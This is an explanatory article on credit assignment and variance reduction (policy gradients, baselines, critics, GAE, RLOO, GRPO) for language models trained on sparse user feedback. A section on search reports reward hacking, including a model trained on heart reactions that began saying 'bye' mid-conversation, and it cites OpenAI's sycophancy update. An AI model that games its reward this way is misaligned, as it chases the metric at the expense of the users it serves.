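# Sparse rewards and credit assignment when language models are trained on user feedback

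## How user reactions become a training signal

Training on user feedback uses what people do after reading a language model's answers to improve the model. Some people tap a heart or a thumbs-down. Others keep the code the model wrote, ask for a correction, or come back the next day. Companies record this behaviour, convert it into numerical rewards, and adjust the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on ChatGPT among the signals the company uses, and Meta and Cursor, the maker of a code editor, have described their own systems. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. The main difficulty is an old problem in that field, working out which action earned a reward.

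Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to help her write to her landlord about a deposit. The assistant's first message asks which country she lives in and when she moved out. Its second explains the deadline for landlords there to return deposits. Its third is a draft letter, which she finds too aggressive. Its fourth is a calmer draft, and she taps the thumbs-up under it. We can't tell from the thumbs-up alone how much each message contributed to it.

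The user reacted to the fourth message, but the letter cites the right deadline only because of the question in the first. She may have liked the explanation in the second message just as much without reacting to it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It reports the same pattern in real traffic, where users often skipped the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and reacted to the final, concrete answer.

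A turn is one complete model message, so the tenant's conversation has four. The trajectory is everything the model produced and received along the way. The policy is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability in a given context. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, write this compactly. Let $o_0$ be the user's opening request, $y_1$ the model's first message and $o_1$ the user's reply to it. Before its $t$-th message the model has the history

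$$x_t = (o_0, y_1, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1})$$

and it draws the message $y_t$ from the policy $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. Each message consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A reward is a number for a trajectory or some part of it, say 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for none. A reward model is a second model that predicts such numbers from the text, so it can score answers that no user has ever seen.

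Credit assignment means working out how much each token, step or turn contributed to the reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem in language models, gives a precise definition that can be applied to the tenant example. The clarifying question's credit is the average reward over many continuations that begin with the question, minus the average over many that begin with some other message, from the same point and under the same conditions. The credit therefore depends on the other message, and is large if that message is a refusal but may be zero if it is a lucky guess at the country.

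Nobody can rerun a conversation with a real tenant, and Zhang shows that a text log alone may not reveal even whether the credit is positive or negative. A model might ask a clarifying question in half of its conversations and get a thumbs-up in all of them, with the decision to ask depending on something the log omits, such as the contents of an uploaded file. Perhaps the users who got a question would have withheld the thumbs-up without it, while the others would have been happy either way. The question's average credit is then +½. Or perhaps the users who got a question would have been just as happy without it, while the others would have found one annoying. The average credit is then −½. Both cases produce the same log, so collecting more of it would not show which is true.

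### Sparse, delayed and aggregated

User feedback tends to be sparse, delayed and aggregated at once, and these properties are easily mistaken for a single problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the literature often confuses sparsity with delay.

A sparse reward is absent or identical for nearly all outputs. In Meta's work on heart reactions, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, put the share of the assistant's messages that get a heart at about 0.1%. A million messages therefore yield about a thousand hearts, and the remaining 999,000 messages all carry the same zero. The survey of temporal credit assignment makes the idea exact by asking how much an action reveals about the reward to come. A task is $\varepsilon$-information-sparse if

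$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Z \mid s,a)\,\|\,P(Z \mid s)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $Z$ is the total reward that follows, $s$ is the situation and $a$ is the action. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. Even under the most informative policy, knowing which action the model took barely changes the forecast of its reward. For example, an answer that doubles the chance of a heart raises it only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

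A reward is delayed when the model produces more outputs before the reward for an earlier one arrives. The tenant's thumbs-up came three turns after the clarifying question. A return visit the next day, which Han and colleagues list among the possible signals, comes later still. Delayed rewards need not be rare, since every action can have a later consequence. Delay is a problem because most credit assignment methods treat closeness in time as a sign of responsibility, and so reinforce whatever happened just before the reward.

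With aggregated feedback, one number summarises reactions to many outputs, turns or users. Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, study it in a bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions with unknown average rewards. At the end of round $t$ the learner sees only

$$X_t = \sum_{l \le t} R_l \cdot \mathbb{I}\{l + \tau_l = t\},$$

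the sum of all earlier rewards $R_l$ whose delay $\tau_l$ happens to run out in that round. It cannot tell which choices contributed. An advertiser is in this position when a sale follows several showings of different adverts, and so is a doctor whose patient improves after several treatments.

For language models, aggregated figures typically come from A/B tests, which assign users at random to two versions and compare their average behaviour. Nie and colleagues ran week-long tests, each of which measured the percentage change in engagement for an entire model version. Pike-Burke and colleagues prove that a bandit learner loses little from aggregation if it knows the expected delay and can repeat one action for long stretches, so that most of the rewards it receives come from that action. Without control over the actions, or further information about where the rewards came from, they consider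 the problem hopeless. An A/B test is similar in that it shows one version to the same group for a whole week, so the company learns which version did better but not which messages made the difference.

Feedback can be rare, delayed, or spread over many messages, and these three properties don't always occur together. Users rarely leave hearts, but each heart is attached to a particular message. A company can record whether each user returns the next day, so that signal is plentiful, but it arrives a day late and covers everything the user read the day before. A technique that makes up for the rarity of hearts may not help a model learn from return visits.

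### From a log to a new model

The cycle begins with a log of conversations. Kleine Buening and colleagues split each conversation into triples of history, answer and next user message, $(x_t, y_t, o_t)$. The tenant's conversation would yield three triples, because she taps an icon after the fourth answer and writes nothing. They used about 20,000 public conversations between users and OpenAI's models. Around 6,000 of these ended after one answer, so they had no follow-up message. The other 14,000 gave roughly 50,000 triples. Meta has more traffic than it can use. Nie and colleagues filter it for privacy and safety, remove near-duplicate prompts, and limit each chatbot character to 3% of the sample.

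Next the company labels each answer. The simplest rule for reactions is 1 if the user tapped the icon and 0 otherwise. Nie and colleagues also recorded whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) separates what a user thinks of an answer from whether the user reacts at all. Users like or copy an answer only if they both view it favourably and decide to act on that view, so a 0 may mean that the user disliked the answer or just that the user never taps anything.

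Written replies contain more information, though they have to be interpreted first. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether using the content of such replies (for example, that the user wanted clarification) improves a model more than using only whether they were positive or negative. The content helped on a benchmark of short questions written by people for testing, but not on longer, more complex questions.

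The company can now fit a reward model to the labels or update the language model directly from the recorded behaviour. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor does the latter with its coding model. Nie and colleagues say they chose reward models because engagement is not differentiable, meaning that no formula links a small change in the weights to a change in the metric. That alone does not make a reward model necessary, because policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of sampled outputs in proportion to the reward that followed them, need no such formula. However, these methods need a reward for each sampled output, which a reward model can provide but a weekly average over users cannot.

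OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update in which the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and the training program changes the model's weights so that higher-rated responses become more likely. Thumbs data is only one of these signals, so its effect depends on how heavily it counts relative to the others. It also depends on how much of the conversation is trained at once. Nie and colleagues treat the logged history as fixed and train only the next message, so the tenant's thumbs-up is never credited to the clarifying question. The question is trained only when the log happens to be cut just before it, and then on whatever score the reward model gives it.

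Finally, the company tests the new version on some of its users, deploys it, and starts logging again. In these tests, Meta usually gave 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the current one. Meta reports that seven of the eight versions it deployed after the public launch in July 2024 raised engagement. Cursor completes the cycle in about five hours.

Fresh logs are useful because conversations change when the model changes. For one A/B test, Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions. The copy trained on recent prompts scored 10.6% higher on engagement depth, a measure of how much the chatbot is used by people who use it at all.

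### Annotators and maths checks

The established alternative is to pay annotators to read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Every pair gets a label immediately, and because the prompt is the same, the choice reflects a difference between the answers. A live user normally sees only one answer, so the company never finds out how she would have reacted to another.

Annotators are noisy too. When Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair, a reward model trained on the unanimous pairs predicted other unanimous verdicts 71% of the time, compared with 67% for an untrained model. With labels picked at random from one of the three annotators, training brought no gain. The team still used annotators' rankings as its main reward and gave user signals a secondary role, because it could control the quality of the rankings. Han and colleagues, also at Meta, were more concerned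 that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not want what ordinary users want.

Automatic checks of maths answers differ even more from user reactions. A program compares the model's final answer with the known solution and returns 1 or 0. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 learned from rewards of this kind. According to Zhang, its attempts at problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, averaged about 23,000 tokens. Researchers call this reward sparse too, because a single number covers all those tokens. But the program scores every attempt as soon as it ends, and the model can try the same problem a hundred times. Most messages from a deployed assistant get no reaction, and developers can't rerun the conversation with the same person in the same mood.

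### Search and reward hacking

A reward model can also be used outside training, in search, which means generating many candidate answers, or partial answers, and keeping those that a fixed scorer rates highest. In a best-of-four search, the language model writes four versions of the tenant's letter, the scorer gives them 0.31, 0.74, 0.52 and 0.66, and the tenant receives the second. The language model's weights don't change. Nie and colleagues use the same method to prepare training data. For each logged prompt, they generate several candidates and add the highest-scoring one to the next model's training examples if its score clears a threshold.

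Choosing outputs by score favours whatever the scorer overrates. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve its purpose. For example, users tended to put hearts on farewells, so Meta's model trained on heart reactions began saying "bye" mid-conversation. A best-of-four search can pick an overrated letter only if the four include one, whereas training makes such letters more common with each update. Users of the resulting model then supply the labels for the next scorer.

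Many of the remedies for sparse and delayed reward were developed for simulated tasks and mathematics, where researchers can rerun an episode and get a reward they can match to each run. They can't count on any of this with a deployed assistant. The question is which of those remedies still work when the reward comes from users, and which failures they don't fix.

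## The policy gradient, its noise and the baseline

To update the weights, a policy-gradient method needs only the probability the model gave its output and the reward that followed. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) describes the basic version, called REINFORCE. Its updates point in the right direction on average, but a single update can be almost entirely noise. The usual way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline from the reward. This works well when rewards are common but hardly helps when they are as rare as hearts.

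### Deriving the estimator

Call the $t$-th token that the model writes $a_t$, and call everything before it $s_t$: the prompt, the model's earlier tokens and the user's replies so far. A trajectory $\tau$ contains $T$ of the model's tokens and earns a total reward $R(\tau)$. Training tries to raise the average reward

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau),$$

where $P_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability of the whole trajectory when the model has weights $\theta$. Changing the weights makes some trajectories likelier and others less likely, but it leaves the reward of each one as it was. The gradient, which is the direction in which a small change in the weights raises $J$ fastest, is therefore

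$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_\tau \nabla_\theta P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau).$$

Nobody can compute this directly, because the sum runs over every conversation that could take place. The derivative of a logarithm offers a way round. Since $\nabla \log P = \nabla P / P$, we can replace $\nabla P$ with $P\,\nabla \log P$ and get

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

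The right-hand side is an average over conversations that the current model has, so a sample of them is enough for an estimate.

The probability of a trajectory is the probability of each token the model wrote, multiplied by the probability of each thing the user wrote back. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The user's terms don't contain $\theta$, so their gradient is zero, and for one sampled conversation the estimate is

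$$\hat g = R(\tau) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

A company using this formula doesn't need a theory of how tenants respond to letters. Changing the policy changes which replies the model receives, but Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999) proved in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* that the exact gradient has no separate term for that effect.

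### One reward for every token

$R(\tau)$ is outside the sum, so it multiplies every token's term. Say the model's four messages to the tenant come to 600 tokens. Her thumbs-up makes $R = 1$, and the update raises the log-probability of all 600 tokens, including those in the draft she rejected. If she taps nothing, $R = 0$ and the conversation has no effect on the weights.

The tokens share a multiplier, but they don't all produce updates of the same size. In the simplest case, a choice between two options controlled by one weight, the gradient of the log-probability is one minus the probability of the option chosen. A token the model was already sure of therefore produces very little update, while an unlikely one produces a large update.

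Williams describes this as "essentially spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times", and notes that REINFORCE was especially slow in simulations with a single reward at the end. Zhang calls the uniform treatment crude but workable for shorter outputs. The problem gets worse as outputs get longer. In one software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such a run fails because of one wrong tool call on turn 3, dozens of correct steps after it receive the same penalty as the mistake.

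The estimate is still correct on average. If the greeting in the letter doesn't affect the thumbs-up, the update will favour "Dear" after some conversations and "Hello" after others. These pushes cancel over enough conversations, but until then they add noise. If only one token in 600 mattered, and all the terms were of similar size, the variance of the estimate would be roughly 600 times that of the one useful term. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) give the general reason in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, which is that the longer the episode, the more the effect of each action is mixed up with those of earlier and later actions.

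### Reward-to-go and discounting

Some of this noise is easy to remove if rewards arrive along the way. Suppose the tenant had also put a heart on the explanation in the second message. REINFORCE would credit that heart to the letter as well, although the model had not yet written the letter when she tapped. The remedy is to multiply each token's term by the reward-to-go, which counts only rewards from that token onwards:

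$$G_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} r_{t'}.$$

Dropping the earlier rewards does not change the expected gradient. At any point in the text, the gradients of the log-probabilities of the possible next tokens average to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big] = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

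The probabilities of the possible next tokens sum to one, so a change that raises some of them must lower others. For this reason, the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability averages to zero. An earlier reward is the same whichever token comes next, so multiplying this gradient by it still gives an average of zero and adds only noise.

When the only reward comes at the end, $G_t$ equals $R$ for every token, so replacing $R$ with $G_t$ changes nothing. This is true of the tenant's single thumbs-up and of a reward from a program that checks the final answer to a maths problem.

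Discounting does change the multiplier. It scales a reward that arrives $l$ steps later by $\gamma^l$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so the multiplier for token $t$ from a final reward $R$ is $\gamma^{T-t}R$. Schulman and colleagues use discounting only to reduce noise. Effects that take much longer than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps drop out of the estimate, which lowers the variance but biases the gradient if those effects are real.

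Their simulated two-legged robot learned to walk best with $\gamma$ between 0.99 and 0.995. At a hundredth of a second per step, this gives a horizon of one to two seconds, which seems reasonable for a stumble. Over the tenant's 600 tokens, a $\gamma$ of 0.99 would give the first word of the clarifying question about 0.2% of the credit given to the last word of the letter. The letter has the right deadline because of that question, so here the discount removes deserved credit along with the noise.

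### Subtracting a baseline

The four versions of the letter scored 0.31, 0.74, 0.52 and 0.66. All four scores are positive, so REINFORCE pushes up the probability of whichever letter it samples, including the worst. The better letters gain probability over the others only because they get larger pushes. Williams points out that in the simplest case, with two actions and rewards that are always positive, the policy follows a random walk that leans towards the better action but has some chance of settling permanently on the worse one.

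A baseline $b$ is a reference value subtracted from the reward:

$$\hat g = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(R(\tau) - b(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

With $b$ set to the mean score of 0.56, the first and third letters become less likely and the other two more likely. The expected gradient stays exactly the same, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big] = b(s)\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big] = b(s)\cdot 0 = 0.$$

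The proof moves $b$ outside the average over actions, which is allowed only if $b$ has the same value for every action. The baseline may depend on anything that came before the action, such as the prompt or the user's previous replies. If it depends on the action itself, the gradient generally changes. If $b$ is the reward itself, for example, the reward minus $b$ is always zero and the model learns nothing. Williams therefore lets the baseline be a running average of past rewards but excludes the current one. A popular choice for language models is the average reward of several answers to the same prompt.

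Many baselines satisfy this condition, and some reduce the noise more than others. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, derived the best one. For a single weight and a single action, write $g$ for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. The variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[(R-b)\,g\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[g^2 (R-b)^2\big] - \big(\mathbb{E}[g R]\big)^2.$$

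Only the first term contains $b$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g^2 R]}{\mathbb{E}[g^2]}.$$

With many weights, $g^2$ becomes the squared length of the gradient vector, and $b^*$ minimises the sum of the variances over all the weights. This $b^*$ is an average reward in which outputs with large gradients count for more. Any other constant $b$ adds $\mathbb{E}[g^2]\,(b-b^*)^2$ to the variance. The plain mean reward is therefore a good choice when the size of the gradient is mostly unrelated to the reward, and a poorer choice when rewarded outputs tend to be improbable under the model. The difference may be small in practice. Williams cites simulations by Peter Dayan in which learning was only slightly faster with the optimal baseline than with the mean.

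### When success is rare

Consider a policy with a single weight $w$ and two actions. It picks the good action, which always earns 1, with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. Otherwise it picks the bad action, which earns 0. The gradient of the log-probability is $1-p$ for the good action and $-p$ for the bad one.

Without a baseline, the estimate is $1-p$ with probability $p$ and zero the rest of the time. Its average is $p(1-p)$, the true gradient, and its variance is

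$$p(1-p)^2 - p^2(1-p)^2 = p(1-p)^3.$$

Now subtract the mean reward, which is $p$. The estimate becomes $(1-p)^2$ after the good action and $p^2$ after the bad one. The average is still $p(1-p)$, and the variance is

$$p(1-p)^4 + (1-p)p^4 - p^2(1-p)^2 = p(1-p)(1-2p)^2.$$

Averaging $N$ samples divides the variance by $N$. Without a baseline, the noise (the standard deviation of the average) has come down to the size of the signal when

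$$N = \frac{p(1-p)^3}{p^2(1-p)^2} = \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

| Chance of the good action | Variance, no baseline | Variance, mean reward as baseline | Share removed | Samples until signal equals noise, no baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.0729 | 0.0576 | 21% | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.00970 | 0.00951 | 2% | 99 |
| 0.001 | 0.000997 | 0.000995 | 0.2% | 999 |

At $p = 0.5$, the estimate with a baseline is 0.25 after either action, so one sample gives the exact gradient. At $p = 0.001$, the estimate without a baseline is zero in 999 samples out of 1,000 and about a thousand times too large in the other one. The baseline changes each of those zeros to 0.000001, which is negligible compared with the 0.998 that follows a success. Even with 999 samples, there is a 37% chance that none contains a reward.

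Some of these results depend on the policy having only two actions. The optimal baseline here is $1-p$, which removes all the variance at every value of $p$. At $p = 0.001$ it equals 0.999, so nearly all the learning comes from failures. This works because, with only two actions, making the bad one less likely makes the good one more likely. But choosing 0.999 requires already knowing that the rare action earns the reward. If the common action earned it instead, the optimal baseline would be 0.001. A language model also has an enormous number of possible answers. When training makes one dull letter less likely, its probability spreads over all the others, most of which are no better. The mean reward baseline removes all the variance at $p = 0.5$ only because that is the one point where it happens to equal the optimal baseline.

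Baselines also help little with rare rewards outside the toy example. If rewarded and unrewarded outputs have gradients of about the same size, the mean reward is the best constant baseline, and it removes a share of the variance roughly equal to $p$, or about 0.1% for the hearts that Han and colleagues studied. In the toy example, rewards are rare because the policy usually picks the bad action, so they become common as it improves. But hearts would stay rare even if every answer were excellent, since most users never tap anything.

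A baseline that varies with the context can remove more of the gradient's variance than a constant one, and how much more depends on how the rewards are spread across contexts. Let $p(s)$ be the chance of a reward in context $s$. Under the same assumption about gradient sizes, a baseline equal to $p(s)$ removes a share of about $\mathbb{E}[p(s)^2]/\mathbb{E}[p(s)]$ of the variance. If users gave hearts at a rate of 0.05% in half of all contexts and 0.15% in the other half, this share would be 0.125%, compared with 0.1% for the constant baseline. If all the hearts fell in 1% of contexts, at a rate of 10%, the share would be 10%. To use such a baseline, a company has to predict $p(s)$ from the text.

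### Critics

A critic is a learned model $V(s)$ that predicts the reward still to come from a given point $s$. In the tenant's conversation, it would estimate the chance that she eventually taps the thumbs-up. The simplest way to train one is to sample many conversations and use regression to fit $V$ at each point to the reward that followed.

The critic's most modest use is as a baseline. Subtracting it leaves an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action did than was expected in its context:

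$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average reward after taking action $a$ in context $s$. Schulman and colleagues note that multiplying each gradient term by the true advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance. Sutton and colleagues considered learning a value function essential for rapid learning, and found REINFORCE much slower without one.

A critic can also stand in for rewards that have not arrived yet. The temporal-difference error compares its predictions before and after an action:

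$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The tenant's conversation illustrates this if we treat each message as one action and set $\gamma = 1$. Suppose the critic initially predicts a 20% chance of a thumbs-up. The prediction rises to 30% after she answers the clarifying question and to 35% after the explanation, then falls to 15% when she objects to the aggressive draft. She then gives the calmer draft a thumbs-up. The errors are +0.10, +0.05, −0.20 and +0.85, which add up to 0.80, the difference between the reward of 1 and the initial prediction of 0.20. The aggressive draft gets negative credit even though the conversation ended well. Without a critic, finding that the draft deserved negative credit would require comparing many conversations.

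These temporal-difference errors are useful only if the critic generalizes beyond the conversations it was trained on. If training fits it perfectly to the latest batch, every error in that batch becomes zero and the policy gets no update. To avoid this, Schulman and colleagues update the policy using the old critic before retraining the critic.

### Generalised advantage estimation

The temporal-difference error looks one step ahead and relies on the critic for everything after that. One can also wait $k$ steps, count the rewards that arrive, and use the critic only for the remainder:

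$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = \Big(\sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\gamma^l r_{t+l}\Big) + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t) = \sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\gamma^l \delta_{t+l}.$$

Generalised advantage estimation, or GAE, averages these estimates over all $k$, giving the $k$-step one a weight of $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$. The sum simplifies to

$$\hat A_t^{\mathrm{GAE}} = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1 and sets how quickly later errors fade. In the tenant's case, still with $\gamma = 1$, the credit for each message is:

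| Message | Critic's prediction before it | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | 0.20 | +0.10 | +0.18 | +0.80 |
| Explanation | 0.30 | +0.05 | +0.16 | +0.70 |
| Aggressive draft | 0.35 | −0.20 | +0.23 | +0.65 |
| Calmer draft | 0.15 | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.85 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the actual reward minus the prediction made before the message. The critic is then only a baseline, so by the proof above a bad critic can leave the estimate noisy but cannot bias it. The aggressive draft gets +0.65 even though the user gave the thumbs-up in spite of that draft.

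At $\lambda = 0$ the credit is much less noisy, but any error in the critic's predictions directly affects it. Suppose the critic has not learned that knowing the country matters, and predicts 20% both before and after the clarifying question. The question then gets zero credit in every conversation, however many the company collects. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than variance because more samples reduce variance, while a biased method can converge to a poor policy even with unlimited data.

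In their experiments, values of $\lambda$ between the extremes usually worked best. The walking two-legged robot did best with $\lambda$ between 0.96 and 0.99, while $\lambda = 0$ caused too much bias and poor performance. When the robot had to learn to stand up from lying on its back, $\lambda = 0.96$ and $\lambda = 1$ gave about the same result.

These results may not carry over to chat. The robots received a reward every hundredth of a second, calculated from measurements such as forward speed or head height, so the critic had new information at every step. A critic for the tenant's conversation would have only one tap to learn from.

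Long responses add a further difficulty if each token counts as a step. At $\lambda = 0.96$, an error 300 tokens later has a weight of about five millionths. The thumbs-up then has practically no direct influence on the early tokens, and their credit depends almost entirely on how the critic's predictions change over the rest of the response. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 restores the direct influence but also brings back the noise that GAE was meant to reduce.

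### How accurate critics are on long outputs

It is unclear whether a language model's critic can be trusted that much. Early chat models trained on human preferences used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm whose critic supplies a baseline for every token. Their answers were typically around 500 tokens long, and Zhang says the quality of the critic's baselines is still debated even in this setting. Reasoning models and agents now produce outputs tens or hundreds of times longer.

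When rewards are rare, the critic's training error is a poor measure of its quality. In the earlier case, half of all contexts have a heart rate of 0.05% and half 0.15%. A critic that always predicts 0.1% has a mean squared error of 0.000999. A perfect critic, which predicts the true rate in each context, has an error of 0.00099875, only 0.025% lower. The error therefore barely distinguishes a critic that has learned nothing about what users like from a perfect one. It is also unclear how a given error affects the policy. Schulman and colleagues left open how the critic's error relates to the gradient's error, and Greensmith and colleagues constructed cases in which a deliberately inaccurate critic gives a less noisy gradient than an exact one, with no added bias.

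A more direct test is to cut an output at some token, let the model finish it many times, and compare the average reward with the critic's prediction at that point. Zhang argues that without such a check, a critic's numbers are only predictions and do not establish what a token caused. Feeding the same text back into a model does not restore its exact internal state, which can add noise to the comparison.

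Estimating the value by sampling continuations also takes more samples as rewards become rarer. To estimate the true value to within 10% (one standard error), a developer needs 100 continuations if the chance of success is one half, and about 100,000 if it is 0.1%. For a maths problem, this takes only computing time, since a program marks every attempt. If the reward is a heart from a user, somebody would have to read each of the 100,000 continuations and decide whether to tap.

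## Comparing several answers to the same prompt

A developer can avoid training a critic by having the model answer each prompt several times. For each answer, the average reward of the others estimates how well the model usually does on that prompt, which the critic would otherwise have to predict. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call one such method the workhorse of reasoning training with automatic checks. The model learns only from groups in which some answers score better than others. When successes are as rare as hearts, nearly every group contains only failures.

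### Why developers dropped the critic

One reason to drop the critic was to save memory. PPO needs up to four models in memory at once: the policy, a frozen copy of the starting policy for measuring KL divergence, the reward model and the critic (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, *Back to Basics*, 2024). The critic is typically as large as the policy (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). It is also hard to train when only the last token of an answer receives a reward (*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, 2025).

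Ahmadian and colleagues also questioned whether the critic helped. They trained a chat model with PPO at four values of GAE's $\lambda$. Reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$, where the critic serves only as a baseline, and fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased. They argue that training starts from a pretrained language model that puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so the gradients are already fairly stable, and reducing their noise further isn't worth the bias that a critic introduces.

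They then removed the critic, treated the whole answer as one action, and used other answers to the same prompt as the baseline. The resulting model, trained with four answers per prompt, beat the reference summaries 77.9% of the time as judged by GPT-4, compared with 67.6% for PPO. On a dialogue dataset, the win rates were 64.1% and 32.0%. But the PPO model's replies there averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for the other model, so poor tuning of PPO may explain part of the difference.

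Dropping the critic saves memory but requires generating more answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often generate far more answers per prompt with group methods than with PPO.

### RLOO and GRPO

Suppose the model writes $G$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_G$ to a prompt $x$, and they earn the rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. Leave-one-out REINFORCE, or RLOO, the method that Ahmadian and colleagues tested, gives answer $i$ the advantage

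$$A_i^{\mathrm{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j .$$

The baseline leaves out the answer's own reward, so it doesn't depend on the action, and the gradient stays correct on average. Group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i^{\mathrm{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_j R_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_j (R_j-\mu)^2}.$$

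If a model attempts a maths problem eight times and succeeds once, RLOO gives the correct attempt a baseline of 0, because the other seven failed, and gives each failed attempt a baseline of 1/7. For GRPO, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}/8$, or about 0.33.

| Method | Correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | +1 | −0.14 |
| Group mean subtracted, no division | +0.875 | −0.125 |
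| GRPO | +2.65 | −0.38 |

The group mean includes the answer's own reward, but this does little harm. Bay and Yearick show that $R_i - \mu$ is exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the RLOO advantage, so a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it. Dividing by $\sigma$ has a larger effect.

*A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) writes out GRPO's full objective. In slightly simplified notation, it is

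$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares a token's probability under the current policy with its probability under the version that generated the answer. Once this ratio has moved more than $\epsilon$ from 1 in the direction set by the sign of the advantage, clipping stops the advantage from pushing it further. The last term penalises distance from the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. As in REINFORCE, all tokens in an answer share the same multiplier.

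### What the two divisions change

Let $k$ of the $G$ answers be correct. Write $\bar s_+$ for the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct answers and $\bar s_-$ for the average over the wrong ones. Without the division by $\sigma$, the $k$ correct answers have an advantage of $(G-k)/G$ and the others have $-k/G$. The update for the prompt is then

$$\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-) = \sigma^2(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-).$$

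Dividing by $\sigma$ turns the factor $\sigma^2$ into $\sigma$. Bay and Yearick prove this for rewards of 0 or 1, ignoring clipping, the KL term and division by length. A group with one success in eight answers then gets 66% of the weight of an evenly split group, compared with 44% without dividing by $\sigma$.

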